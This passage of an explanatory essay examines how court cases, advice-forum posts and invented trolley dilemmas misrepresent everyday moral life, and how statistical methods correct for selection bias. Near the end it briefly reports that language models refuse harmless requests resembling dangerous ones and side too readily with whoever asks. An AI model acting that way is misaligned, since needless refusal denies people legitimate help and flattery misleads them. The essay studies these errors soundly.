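
The diary also leaves out some events. To report an event, participants had to notice it and consider it moral or immoral, which is close to the step Felstiner and his co-authors call naming. Anna would have answered "none of the above" if she hadn't minded waiting. Someone in the middle of a quarrel may also have ignored the phone. The median participant answered 80% of the signals.

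Comparing the diary with the forum in more detail is difficult because the studies classified events differently. Hofmann and his co-authors sorted events mainly by moral foundations, a set of broad concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. Yudkin and his co-authors found that several of their forum types, including failing to do what a relative expects, had almost no correlation with those foundations. Forum posts may involve close relationships more often than diary events do. In the diary, 64% of the events that people experienced or witnessed happened in public places and 30% in their own homes or those of friends and family, while more than 80% of forum posts mentioned an identifiable relationship. But this evidence is weak, since people also argue with relatives in public places, and the forum figure includes relationships that may not be close, such as with a manager.

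The survey of worries also contained many dilemmas about relationships. If the lean towards relationships is real, it may come from what people worry about rather than from who uses Reddit. None of these studies followed conflicts from the event to the forum, the way Miller and Sarat followed grievances towards court. A phone diary study could do this by asking participants who report a conflict whether anyone objected, whether the two people settled it, and whether either later asked strangers who was right.

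## Why invented dilemmas are extreme, and what they leave out

Court judgments and forum posts start from something that happened to somebody, whereas a philosopher usually invents a dilemma to test whether a principle is right. Nobody has to complain, sue or post, so none of the filters described so far applies. The philosopher can choose any situation she can imagine, and she tends to choose ones that hardly anyone will ever be in.

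### Cases that separate two principles

The best-known example is the trolley problem. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can stay on a track where five men are working or steer onto a track with one. She expected readers to agree at once that he may steer. She also imagined a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one person and sharing out his organs. The numbers are the same, but most people think the surgeon must not do it. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), Judith Jarvis Thomson asked which difference between the cases explains why we judge them differently.

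Foot's answer relies on the distinction between killing and letting die. The driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so he may kill one rather than five. The surgeon can kill one person or let five die, and killing is worse. Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander who can divert the trolley by pulling a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so pulling the switch seems to be forbidden under Foot's distinction, yet most people think it is allowed. In another of Thomson's versions, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a fat man off a footbridge in front of it, and most people think that is wrong. Philosophers have not settled the matter, as Thomson later changed her mind about the bystander, and Frances Kamm defended a position that Thomson had once held in a Tanner lecture.

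Psychologists call such cases sacrificial dilemmas, because harming one person would save several. They are extreme because philosophers use them to choose between moral principles, and most principles agree about most ordinary situations. Under any of them, Ben should let Anna know that he is running late. So the philosopher looks for a situation where one principle permits an act that another forbids. She makes it a matter of life and death, so that readers can't dismiss it as trivial, and removes anything else that might affect their answer. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) quotes Kamm's comparison of these cases to scientific experiments, which also use artificial conditions to distinguish between theories.

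### What the philosopher decides in advance

Suppose Ben was late to dinner because a colleague asked him at half past six to help finish a report. He faced a conflict between two duties, as in a trolley case, but little else about his situation was similar.

| | Bystander at the switch | Ben at the office |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Certain: one person dies or five do | Uncertain: the report may take ten minutes or an hour, and Anna may not mind |
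| Options | Pull the switch or do nothing | Help now, help after dinner, find someone else, or help for ten minutes and go |
| Information | Complete, with no time to ask anyone | Incomplete, but he can phone Anna |
| People affected | Strangers, alike in every way that matters | A friend and a colleague, both of whom have done him favours |
| Afterwards | The story ends | He will see both of them again and can apologise |
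| Repetition | Happens once | Similar requests come every week |

Each feature in the middle column has a purpose. If the bystander could shout a warning to the workers, everyone would tell her to shout, and Thomson would learn nothing about killing and letting die. But in ordinary life, a decent person's main task is often to think of the equivalent of a shout. Nguyen and colleagues, discussing experiments that give people a ready-made dilemma, make the related point that working out how to describe the problem can itself be an important moral question. Ben, for example, may see his problem as a choice between Anna and his colleague, when his colleague only wanted to know where a file was.

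### Pincoffs on quandaries

In 1971 the philosopher Edmund Pincoffs coined the term "quandary ethics" for treating morality as mainly a matter of solving hard problems. His article *Quandary ethics* was an early attack on this approach. According to *On Pincoffs's Conception of Ethics* (1994), his main complaints were that ancient philosophers put the virtues at the centre of ethics, while modern ones had replaced them with universal rules for action and kept only conscientiousness as a virtue.

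A considerate guest tells his colleagues at lunch that he has to leave at six, so nobody asks him for help at half past six and he never faces Ben's dilemma. If two guests differ only in this habit, a collection of dilemmas will include only the less considerate one. It will also start his story at half past six, after the more important choice of whether to tell his colleagues at lunch.

Others made similar criticisms. *Toward an Ethics of Character*, a theological essay that cites Pincoffs, discusses a dispute over whether to decide moral problems by principle or by context, and argues that both sides were wrong to concentrate on "the problem". Pincoffs later extended his attack to ethical theories in general, calling them "more threats to moral sanity and balance than instruments for their attainment" in a line from his book *Quandaries and Virtues* that the National Humanities Center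 reproduces. According to Kara-Yakoubian's *Three problems with using the trolley dilemma in moral philosophy* (2024), Guy Crain criticises what he calls the trolley method partly because it favours dramatic situations that are rare compared with everyday decisions.

Good character doesn't prevent every quandary, though. A hospital with one kidney and two patients needs a way to choose, however virtuous its doctors are, and it should be able to explain the choice to the patient who doesn't get it. Pincoffs's argument is strongest as a claim about how much of ethics quandaries cover. It gives a reason to doubt that someone who can resolve quandaries has learned most of how to behave well, but it doesn't show that quandaries are unimportant.

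### Fried on ordinary risk

The legal scholar Barbara Fried accepts that people should judge actions, but thinks philosophers have studied the wrong ones. In *What does matter?* (2012), she identifies four features that trolley cases share. Everyone knows in advance what each choice will cause. The person choosing is an individual, not an institution. The potential victims are identifiable people nearby. The choice happens only once, so nobody asks whether the principle behind it would still work if thousands of people followed it.

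Fried argues that, outside crime, almost all harm to others comes from useful activities that carry some risk to people nobody can yet identify. Suppose a delivery firm has 1,000 vans, and each covers 20,000 miles a year. If vans kill one person per 100 million miles, the firm should expect about four deaths over twenty years. Its owner can be nearly as sure as the bystander that somebody will die, though she doesn't know who.

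Suppose a philosopher concludes from trolley cases that nobody may cause one person's death to give many others a small benefit. The owner of a parcel delivery firm would then have to close it, because its vans may kill someone and parcels are a small benefit. Nearly everyone else who drives would have to stop too. If she may carry on because the risk to each person is tiny and a great many people want their parcels, she is weighing many small benefits against a few deaths, which is the kind of reasoning the principle was meant to forbid.

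Fried applies the same argument to contractualists, who hold that an action is permissible only if each affected person could reasonably accept it, however much it benefits everyone else in total. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, she concludes that many of their principles amount to adding up benefits and harms across people under another name. She argues that the other principles work only for "a handful of oddball cases" and would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risks.

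A contractualist could reply that we don't need to add up harms and benefits across people, because each person can accept a very small risk from vans in exchange for their own deliveries. That is a reasonable answer for most of the firm's customers, but a weaker one for a child who walks to school along a busy delivery route and has never ordered anything. Fried's complaint is that the principles drawn from people's verdicts about the trolley apply to almost nothing else, so the verdicts may be correct even if she is right.

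Psychology experiments have the same restriction. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, argues that experiments in which people decide whether to kill one person to save five, with both outcomes certain, have given an oversimplified picture of how ordinary people think about morality. It recommends studying how people respond to risk and to different ratios of people harmed to people saved.

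### Laughing at the footbridge

Foot and Thomson used their cases to make arguments. Psychologists later used them as experimental materials, which works only if the cases show how people normally make moral judgments. In *Revisiting External Validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) doubted that they do. External validity is the extent to which a study's results hold in other situations. Bauman and his co-authors found at least 136 behavioural science papers since 2000 that discussed trolley problems, 65 of which reported new experiments with them.

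One worry was that people don't take the cases seriously. When Bauman and his co-authors surveyed undergraduates, 63% said they had laughed at least a little at the footbridge case and 33% at the switch case, even though the students thought pushing the man was more wrong than pulling the switch. In another of their surveys, participants found trolley problems much less realistic than short descriptions of disputes about abortion or gay marriage. They also found them less realistic than the dilemma psychologists had relied on for almost two decades before trolleys, in which a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug to save his wife's life.

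In class, students asked why there was no other safety mechanism and whether they knew anyone on the track. They doubted that one man's body could stop a trolley. These questions would be sensible in a real emergency, but a student who can't stop asking them isn't answering the experimenter's question. Greene and colleagues (2009) had earlier tried to deal with this by excluding participants who said they couldn't take the story seriously, 5% in one study and 12% in another. Doubts about whether the action would work still affected the remaining participants' choices.

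Bauman and his co-authors also tested whether trolley cases provoke a normal moral reaction. People usually feel uncomfortable around someone who disagrees with their firm moral beliefs. Most participants found the trolley cases fairly unrealistic, and among them, those with firmer beliefs about the right answer were no more uncomfortable with people who disagreed. Firmer beliefs went with more discomfort only among the minority who found the cases more realistic. This suggests that the lack of realism suppresses the reaction, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, people who find trolley cases more realistic may also take moral disagreements more seriously in general.

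They suggest that psychologists keep using dilemmas but choose more believable ones, such as an engineer weighing a product's risks against its benefits, or a manager choosing whom to lay off. This would make the answers more trustworthy, but the cases still wouldn't be ordinary. Managers spend far more time on rotas and leave requests than on layoffs, and a collection of dilemmas would leave out that routine work.

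### Choosing for real mice

If people treat the cases as games, their answers may not match what they would do. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) compared people's answers with their actions at Ghent University. Students first rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person to save several in each of ten written dilemmas. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time. Each saw a cage of five mice and a cage with one mouse, both wired to a machine. The experimenter said the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in twenty seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never gave any shocks. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

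In the laboratory, where students believed the choice might be real, 16% let the shock go to the five mice. Of those who only read about the choice, 34% said they would. The difference was statistically significant, though the two figures come from different groups of students.

Bostyn et al. also checked whether students' answers to the ten written dilemmas predicted their choices. Among those who read the description, students who approved more of sacrifices were more likely to say they would press the button, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (an odds ratio of 1 would mean no connection). Among those who faced the real choice in the laboratory, the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. Students who approved more of sacrifices did have less doubt and discomfort about the real choice.

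Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour, but their evidence for this is weak. The laboratory result pointed in the expected direction, and only about thirty students refused to press the button, so the experiment could have missed a modest connection between hypothetical answers and behaviour. Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data, adding each student's rating of how appropriate it was not to make the sacrifice. The odds ratio rose to 1.56, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and they concluded that the data support neither side. Replying to another critic, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the original study was "far from conclusive" on this point.

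The gap between 16% and 34% doesn't depend on that dispute, but it has its own limitations. The harm was pain to mice, not death to people, and on average the students in the laboratory were 55% sure that no shock would come. Only 12 said they were completely sure, and leaving them out did not change the results. The study also wasn't the first of its kind. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point to their own earlier experiments, in which the harm was that children in Uganda lost meals.

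Plunkett and Greene's broader objection is that critics misunderstand what trolley dilemmas are for. Greene's theory is that people weigh harms and benefits in both the switch and footbridge cases, but that pushing someone also provokes an emotional reaction against it. The evidence for the theory is the contrast between the cases. Similarly, a visual illusion in which two equal lines appear to have different lengths reveals something about how people see, even though it doesn't predict how good their eyesight is. On this view, a trolley case can be valuable even if everybody answers it the same way, because researchers aren't using it to find out who would push.

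### Self-driving cars

Philosophers invented the trolley driver to test principles, but by the 2010s engineers were building self-driving vehicles that might face the same choice. The Moral Machine is an online survey about such vehicles, and Awad and colleagues published its results in 2018. According to *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019), the project sought to crowdsource guidelines for programming them. Each visitor saw about 13 scenarios and chose which of two outcomes the car should bring about in each. The original trolley cases mainly varied how many people would die and whether the agent would kill them or let them die. The Moral Machine added several variables, such as the ages of the people at risk and whether they were passengers or pedestrians.

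The survey drew a very large number of answers from around the world, so it measures precisely which outcomes its visitors preferred in these scenarios. But the number of answers doesn't make the scenarios more like driving. Visitors are told exactly who will die, information a car wouldn't have. Visitors who think a car should ignore people's ages can't say so and must still choose between a child and an old man.

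In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends complain that the question of how to program cars for accidents has dominated the debate. They say it has drawn attention away from who is responsible when a car crashes, how cars should behave around human drivers, and what happens to people who drive for a living. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* also argues that many other software design choices matter far more morally.

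The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues for studying everyday driving in *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, an article for The Conversation. People's interests conflict at crossings, turns and intersections even when nobody is about to die. Having self-driving cars copy human drivers would not solve the problem, because human drivers don't treat everyone equally. Researchers in Portland found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer. No single driver would have found the decision hard, and it would not have led to a lawsuit or made an interesting dilemma. Himmelreich calls extreme situations a distraction from such questions, which he thinks a society has to settle together.

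A calculation with invented figures shows why small decisions can matter more in software than in one person's driving. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian standing at the kerb. If the car keeps its speed, it will hit the pedestrian in one of every 100,000 such approaches. If it slows down, it will hit one in a million, and its passengers will lose three seconds. Over a million approaches, slowing down prevents nine collisions and adds 833 hours of delay, or about 93 hours for each collision prevented. Whoever sets the car's speed near crossings is deciding whether that delay is worthwhile, perhaps without realising it. None of the Moral Machine's scenarios involves a small chance of harm or a short delay, so it doesn't cover this decision.

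### The case for trolley cases

Keeling defends trolley cases against four objections, the first being that they will not happen. In Keeling's summary, Himmelreich had argued that a car going slowly enough to make a real decision is unlikely to be in such a dilemma, while a car going too fast to avoid one is unlikely to have enough control to choose. Some writers reply that there are plausible cases, such as a bus swerving into a car's lane on a narrow bridge. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* gives an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so even one trolley case for every 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year. That rate is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. At the same rate, a car that covers 180,000 miles in its lifetime would have about a 1 in 67,000 chance of meeting a trolley case.

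Keeling's better reply is that it doesn't matter whether the dilemmas happen. The particles of an ideal gas take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No real gas is like this, but physicists still use the ideal gas law because it describes fairly well how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. Similarly, an idealised case can show that some feature of an action affects whether the action is permissible, and real actions may have that feature too.

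For example, De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez wrote that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm, and that improvements in this were "utterly unlikely to come from considering trolley dilemmas". Keeling agrees that the dilemmas won't make cars better at avoiding harm, but argues that if only harm mattered, the surgeon would have to kill his patient. He also imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him, but surely it is allowed to brake instead. Keeling concludes that designers should consider more than the amount of harm. This is a good argument against the view that only harm counts, but it is less clear that De Freitas and his co-authors held that view. Someone can think avoiding harm is a driver's main goal without thinking it is the whole of morality.

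Another objection is that real drivers deal with risk, while trolley cases have certain outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, in which a car would choose the action *a* with the highest value of:

cr(w₁) × u(x₁) + cr(w₂) × u(x₂) + …

Each w is a way the world might be, such as the pedestrian stepping out or staying on the kerb, and cr(w) is the probability the car assigns to it. Doing *a* in that world leads to outcome x, and u(x) is how good or bad x is. Trolley cases only help us work out u. They can show, for instance, whether killing someone is worse than letting them die, and we have to decide what is valuable before we can calculate an average of values.

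This answers the claim that trolley cases are irrelevant to risk, but it doesn't fully answer Fried. The car at the crossing needs a value for how much a collision matters compared with a few seconds' delay to many people. Showing that killing is worse than letting die doesn't provide that value, and the choice at the crossing isn't between killing and letting die.

Keeling thinks the objection is decisive against rules, designed by some philosophers, that take a trolley case as input and tell the car whom to hit. A real car would not know how many people were in danger, and engineers increasingly build driving systems that learn from data instead of following written rules. He wants philosophers to explain what makes an action right, and designers to use that explanation along with other considerations. He also accepts Himmelreich's point that the public has to find the result acceptable,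 but denies that acceptance is enough, since a majority could endorse something immoral. This is a reason not to treat the Moral Machine's answers as instructions.

The comparison with gases has a weak point, because physicists can measure the pressure of a real gas and so know when the ideal gas law fails, but nobody can measure permissibility. Shelly Kagan also argued in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) that a feature that matters in one pair of cases may not matter in another. Keeling answers that we should assume the feature also matters in real situations unless there is good reason to think they are radically different. Fried would say she has given such a reason. Researchers could make progress by testing whether the distinctions philosophers found in trolley cases also affect people's judgments about ordinary driving, where the car might only make an accident slightly more likely.

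### Counterexamples and estimates

Whether an invented case's rarity matters depends on what someone uses the case for. A principle that claims to cover every situation fails if it gives the wrong answer in one. The surgeon case is therefore a fair objection to the view that only harm matters, even if no surgeon has ever considered doing this.

Estimating behaviour takes much more than refuting a universal claim, because the cases must resemble the ones people meet and the answers must resemble what people would do. In the experiment with mice, 34% refused in the written answers and 16% refused in the laboratory. Either result refutes the claim that everyone will accept harm to one in order to spare five. But a researcher who used the written answers to predict how many people will refuse when the choice is real would get about twice the right number.

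Any learner, whether a student or a language model, that reads hundreds of dilemmas and then advises someone like Ben could make the same mistake. If the dilemmas are good, it may learn which considerations can override others, but it won't learn how often they conflict, or that phoning Anna would probably have removed the conflict.

This gap is harder to fill than the gap in court records. Someone with a sample of trials may be able to find out from insurers' files or old court rolls what share of similar disputes went to trial. Nobody drew the trolley problem from a larger set of real events, so no comparable share exists.

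## What a learner can recover from selected cases

Judgments and forum posts record only some real events, and a learner might hope to infer the rest from them. Economists faced the same problem with surveys that only some people answer, and James Heckman won a Nobel prize for work on correcting for it. How much a learner can recover depends on why people wrote up some events and not others, and on how much detail they gave.

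### Ten thousand late guests

In this example with invented figures, 10,000 guests arrive late for dinner, and what matters most is how long the host waits without hearing from them. Of these guests, 9,000 send word before they are due, and none of them is in the wrong. Another 500 leave the host waiting more than twenty minutes without a message, and all of them are in the wrong.

The remaining 500 guests are the close cases. They send word or turn up within twenty minutes of the agreed time, and the hosts' waits are spread evenly across that range. The chance that the guest is in the wrong rises steadily from 0% for no wait to 100% for twenty minutes, so half of the 500 are in the wrong. Ben is one of the 500. Anna had heard nothing for ten minutes when his message came, so the chance that he was in the wrong is 50%. Whether he actually was depends on details that written accounts leave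 out, such as whether he had a phone signal.

People write most often about disputed cases, less often about a guest who was plainly rude, and rarely about one who sent word.

| Host's wait without word | Late guests | In the wrong | Chance that someone writes it up | Recorded cases | In the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0 |
| Up to 20 minutes | 500 | 250 | 1 in 5 | 100 | 50 |
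| Over 20 minutes | 500 | 500 | 1 in 50 | 10 | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 750 (7.5%) | | 119 | 60 (50%) |

A random sample of 119 late guests would include about 107 who sent word, 6 close cases and 6 clearly rude guests.

### When only the facts affect recording

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, sorts biased samples by what an example's chance of inclusion depends on. That chance can depend only on features the learner can see (selection on the facts), on how the case came out, even among cases with the same visible facts (selection on the verdict), or on both.

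The late guests are an example of selection on the facts. Out of 100 guests like Ben, 50 would be in the wrong. Someone writes up one in five whatever the verdict, which leaves 10 guests in the wrong and 10 who are not, so the chance is still 50%. In general:

P(wrong | facts, recorded) = P(wrong | facts) × P(recorded | facts, wrong) ÷ P(recorded | facts)

When cases are selected on the facts, the last two terms are equal and cancel, so the chance of wrongdoing given the facts is the same in the record as in the city, no matter how unusual the mix of recorded cases is.

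The record is also a very good guide to where the verdict changes. Suppose a learner is given that the chance of wrongdoing rises steadily over a twenty-minute span, but not where the span starts. It could estimate the ten-minute point with a typical error of about 50 seconds from the 100 recorded close cases, compared with more than three minutes from the 6 close cases in a random sample.

Zadrozny tested the principle with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of a verdict. She fitted one curve to 1,000 artificial points and another to a sample that favoured points with high values, and the two curves were the same. She then trained four kinds of classifier on a standard set of census records, with people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data. With logistic regression, the biased sample did less harm as it grew. With naive Bayes,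 which treats each feature as separate evidence, adding more of the biased data increased the errors. Decision trees did surprisingly well on the biased sample, while a support vector machine did somewhat worse with it however much data it had.

Some methods use only the chance of each verdict given the facts, while others also use how common each set of facts is. Selecting cases by their facts distorts only how common each set of facts is.

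### Ordinary cases, defaults and vague questions

The nine recorded guests who sent word represent 9,000 people. If 900 of those people had something in common, such as sending the message through another guest, there would be a 39% chance that none of them was recorded, even though they outnumber all the guests who were in the wrong. In that case, a learner asked about such a guest would have to rely on cases that differ in the one respect that might matter.

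Any default taken from the record is also wrong. A learner that knows only that a guest was late should put the chance that he was in the wrong at 7.5%, but half of the recorded guests were in the wrong. Thresholds taken from the record are wrong for the same reason. If a program ranked all 10,000 late guests by how badly they behaved and blamed the worst half, to match the record, it would blame 5,000 guests, at least 4,250 of them unfairly.

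A learner could know the facts of every recorded case and still make this mistake when someone asks a vague question. If a host says only that her guest was late, her question covers guests who sent word and guests who didn't. The table compares the recorded cases that fit each description with all the late guests who fit it.

| What the host says | Recorded guests in the wrong | All such guests in the wrong |
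|---|---|---|
| He was late | 50% | 7.5% |
| He was late and sent no word beforehand | 55% | 75% |
| He was late and I heard nothing for ten minutes | 50% | 50% |

A learner trained on the record is far too harsh on a guest who was merely late and too lenient on one who sent no word beforehand. It is too lenient because people are ten times as likely to write up a close case as a case of a clearly rude guest. The learner judges correctly only from the full description.

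If the data leave out how long each host waited, selection that depends on the facts becomes selection that depends on the verdict. People write up 8% of late guests who were in the wrong and 0.64% of the others, because those in the wrong tend to have kept their hosts waiting longer. Zadrozny therefore advises including every variable that affects selection, even if it has no direct effect on the outcome. For example, predicting a drug's side effects requires knowing whatever doctors considered when they decided which patients should get it. For late guests, one such variable might be how easily the host takes offence.

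If the visible facts fully determine the verdict, there is no difference between the two kinds of selection. In Priest and Klein's model, as Lee and Klerman set it out, a reader who knew each driver's exact speed could infer the 30 mph limit from any large set of trials that included speeds just above and just below it, but in practice the reader has only the witnesses' estimates of those speeds.

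### Correcting for selection on the verdict

Suppose people write up a share *w* of the guests who were in the wrong and a share *a* of the others, regardless of the wait. The odds that a guest was in the wrong are the number in the wrong divided by the number who were not. Recording multiplies the top of that fraction by *w* and the bottom by *a*, so:

true odds = recorded odds × (a ÷ w)

In the first invented example, with 1,000 late guests, the recorded odds were 20 to 9 and *a* ÷ *w* was one twentieth. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 9, which matches the true base rate of 10%.

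Recording rates are often unknown, but the base rate may be available from a survey or a census. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, set out the correction using only the base rate τ and the share ȳ of recorded cases with the same verdict:

a ÷ w = (τ ÷ (1 − τ)) × ((1 − ȳ) ÷ ȳ)

They were interested in rare events such as wars. They counted every pair of countries once for each year since the Second World War, and only 1,042 of the 303,814 entries were at war. Gathering good data on all the peaceful pairs would be very expensive, so they recommend keeping every war and a small random sample of the rest. Suppose a researcher keeps two peaceful pairs for each war, and a model trained on this sample gives some pair a 50% chance of war. Correcting for how rare war is in the full data lowers that to 0.7%.

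Logistic regression computes the logarithm of the odds by adding a constant to a weight for each fact. If the model has the right form, selecting cases by their verdict distorts only the constant, so only the constant needs correcting. A researcher who has only the wars and a sample of peaceful pairs of countries can therefore estimate how much a shared border raises the odds of war, but needs the base rate to estimate how likely war is.

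King and Zeng warn that a sample chosen by outcome is often selected on the facts as well, in ways that are hidden. Suppose a researcher compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The patients also sought medical care, found the right specialist and had the right tests, so differences between the groups reflect both what causes cancer and who sees doctors. Comparing the patients with people who had the same test and were healthy would avoid this, but the results would apply only to people who get tested. Comparing rude guests from an advice forum with polite ones from a telephone survey would cause a similar problem.

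### The same record from two different cities

The correction does harm when cases are selected on their facts. Suppose a learner has the 119 recorded cases from the city of 10,000 late guests and finds from a survey that 7.5% of late guests are in the wrong. The formula gives a ÷ w as about 0.08, which correctly lowers the estimate for late guests in general from 50% to 7.5%. But it gives Ben a 7.4% chance of being in the wrong, when his true chance is 50%. For a guest who sent no word beforehand, it lowers the estimate from 55% to 9%, when the true chance is 75%.

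A learner cannot tell from the 119 cases whether the correction is appropriate, because the two cities in the table would produce exactly the same record. In one, the chance that someone writes up a guest depends on the length of the wait, as before. In the other, people write up 8% of the guests who are in the wrong and 0.64% of the rest, however long the wait is.

| Host's wait | Verdict | Recorded cases | Late guests, if recording depends on the wait | Late guests, if it depends on the verdict |
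|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Acceptable | 9 | 9,000 | 1,411 |
| Up to 20 minutes | Acceptable | 50 | 250 | 7,839 |
| Up to 20 minutes | Wrong | 50 | 250 | 625 |
| Over 20 minutes | Wrong | 10 | 500 | 125 |

Each city has 10,000 late guests, 750 of them in the wrong, so even a learner who knows the base rate can't tell which city the record came from. But a guest like Ben is in the wrong 50% of the time if recording depends on the wait, and only 7% of the time if it depends on the verdict.

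Counting ordinary late guests, without judging them, would settle the question. There would be 500 close cases if recording depends on the wait and 8,464 if it depends on the verdict. Zadrozny points out that such data are often easy to get. For example, a hospital knows how a drug affected only the patients who took it, but it has records on the others too. If recording depends on both the facts and the verdict, she thinks the link between them cannot be learned from the selected sample alone. The learner would also need to know whatever else determined the selection, for unrecorded cases as well as recorded ones.

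When Kastellec and Lax's simulated court chose only the close cases in which it had ruled against the police, the share of unlawful searches in the sample was 30 percentage points too high, compared with 11 points when it chose close cases regardless of the verdict. The estimated weight against searching a home was also much too large, at −5.2 instead of −2.77.

Real collections probably involve both kinds. People who post on a forum about their own conduct tend to have a defence and may leave out details that would weaken it.

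### Importance weighting

If a learner knows how likely each case was to be recorded, it can weight each one by the inverse of that chance, a method called importance weighting. A recorded guest who sent word then counts as 1,000 people, a close case as 5 and a clearly rude guest as 50. The weights add up to 10,000, and the weighted share of guests in the wrong is 7.5%.

Zadrozny proved that this weighting gives the right average for any quantity when selection depends only on the facts of a case and every kind of case has some chance of being selected. She checked it on records of donations to a charity, where the average gift was $15.62. She kept 90% of the donors with higher incomes and 30% of the others, which made the average gift too high. Over 1,000 repetitions, the weighted averages centred on $15.62, though they varied slightly more.

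Weighting matters most for testing a learner. Suppose one rule blames any guest who keeps the host waiting more than ten minutes. It is wrong about a quarter of the close cases and none of the others, so it misjudges 25 of the 119 recorded guests (21%) but only 125 of all 10,000 (1.25%). A second rule gives the same verdicts, except that it also blames one in ten of the guests who sent word. It would misjudge about 26 recorded guests, only one more than the first rule, but 1,025 of all 10,000, about eight times as many. Zadrozny argues that correcting for selection is more important in testing than in training, because an average over all cases always depends on how common each kind is.

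With weights, the estimated error of the ten-minute rule is 1.25%, which is correct. The suspicious rule is harder to test because only nine recorded guests sent word. There is a 39% chance that it clears all nine, in which case the two rules look equally good in the weighted test. Each of the nine that it blames adds 10 percentage points to its estimated error. The effective sample size, a common measure of this problem, is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, or 100,000,000 ÷ 9,027,500, which is about 11. For estimating a citywide average, the 119 cases are about as informative as 11 random ones.

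In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014), Liu and Ziebart also warn that reweighting leads to large errors with few labelled examples and strong selection. They propose instead training a classifier to guard against the worst case.

Whether weights help in training depends on whether the model can represent the true pattern. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved that with plenty of data, equal weights are best if the model has the right form. If it doesn't, the best weight for each example is how common its facts are in the population divided by how common they are in the sample. The simplest model of late guests gives everyone the same verdict. Trained on the unweighted record, it would predict blame for every late guest, by 60 cases to 59. With weights, it would predict blame for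 none, by 9,250 to 750. A model that could represent the steady rise over twenty minutes would not need the weights, which would only make its estimates noisier.

### Active learning

Active learning is a machine-learning method for building samples of close cases on purpose. A program picks the examples it is likely to learn most from out of a large unlabelled pool, and people label them. A record full of close cases gives a learner some of the same benefit by accident. But researchers using active learning know what was in the pool and how likely each example was to be picked, while someone with a shelf of law reports knows neither.

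Active learning also has a known bias. A model's average error is usually higher on the chosen examples than on the whole pool, because the chosen ones are harder (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021, *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*). Farquhar and colleagues looked at the 15 most-cited peer-reviewed papers that built on a well-known method for choosing images to label. Only two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it.

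Ordinary importance weights don't quite work here, because the program cannot pick the same example twice and the chances change after every choice. Farquhar and his co-authors derived a weight that allows for this:

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

N is the size of the pool, M is the number of labelled examples, and q is the chance the program gave the example it picked at step m. If the program picks at random, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. If a program chose 119 of the 10,000 late guests with the same preferences as the people who wrote them up, then on the first pick a guest who sent word would get a weight of about 12 and a close case about 0.07.

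In their experiments, the weights removed the bias from the estimates of error. They also improved training for linear regression, which fits a straight line and can't follow a curved pattern exactly. But neural networks trained to recognise images of handwritten digits or clothing did no better with the weights, and usually slightly worse.

Farquhar and his co-authors explain this by a second bias in the opposite direction. A flexible network fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so its training error understates its error on new ones. Choosing hard examples makes the error look too high, and the two biases partly cancel. Removing only one can make the network worse. They still recommend the weights for testing a finished model, where they do little harm, which agrees with Zadrozny's view. Their image networks had about 80,000 parameters, far fewer than a large language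 model has, so the result for training may not apply to one.

Weighting can't correct for a kind of case that had no chance of being selected. Farquhar and his co-authors show that the weighted estimate of error is then too low, on average, by exactly the total error on the missing cases divided by the size of the pool. If nobody ever wrote about a guest who sent word, the estimate for the suspicious rule would be 1.25%, the same as for the ten-minute rule, instead of 10.25%. Someone who didn't know that these 9,000 guests existed would also conclude that 75% of late guests are in the wrong.

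An active learner can avoid this by picking examples at random a small share of the time, so that each has some chance of selection. Nobody can do that for judgments courts have already published, so a learner that has only those must extrapolate, though it might do so correctly. A curve fitted to the close cases would put the chance of wrongdoing near zero for guests who sent word, because the length of the wait determines the answer in both kinds of case. But if some of those guests had lied about why they were late, the curve would still put their chance of wrongdoing near zero, and the learner would have no recorded case that showed the error.

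## What AI systems get wrong about routine decisions

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including court judgments, forum posts and philosophers' dilemmas, but the text seldom shows how common each kind of situation is. A model that assumed these situations were typical of everyday life would make predictable mistakes. It might suspect wrongdoing where there is none, or give a verdict when there is nothing to judge. It might overlook an important detail that the writer hasn't pointed out, or refuse a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one. Researchers have found signs of all these mistakes, but unrepresentative training data are a poor explanation for some of them. Chat models also side too readily with the person who asks, which is a very different mistake.

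### Rare events in text

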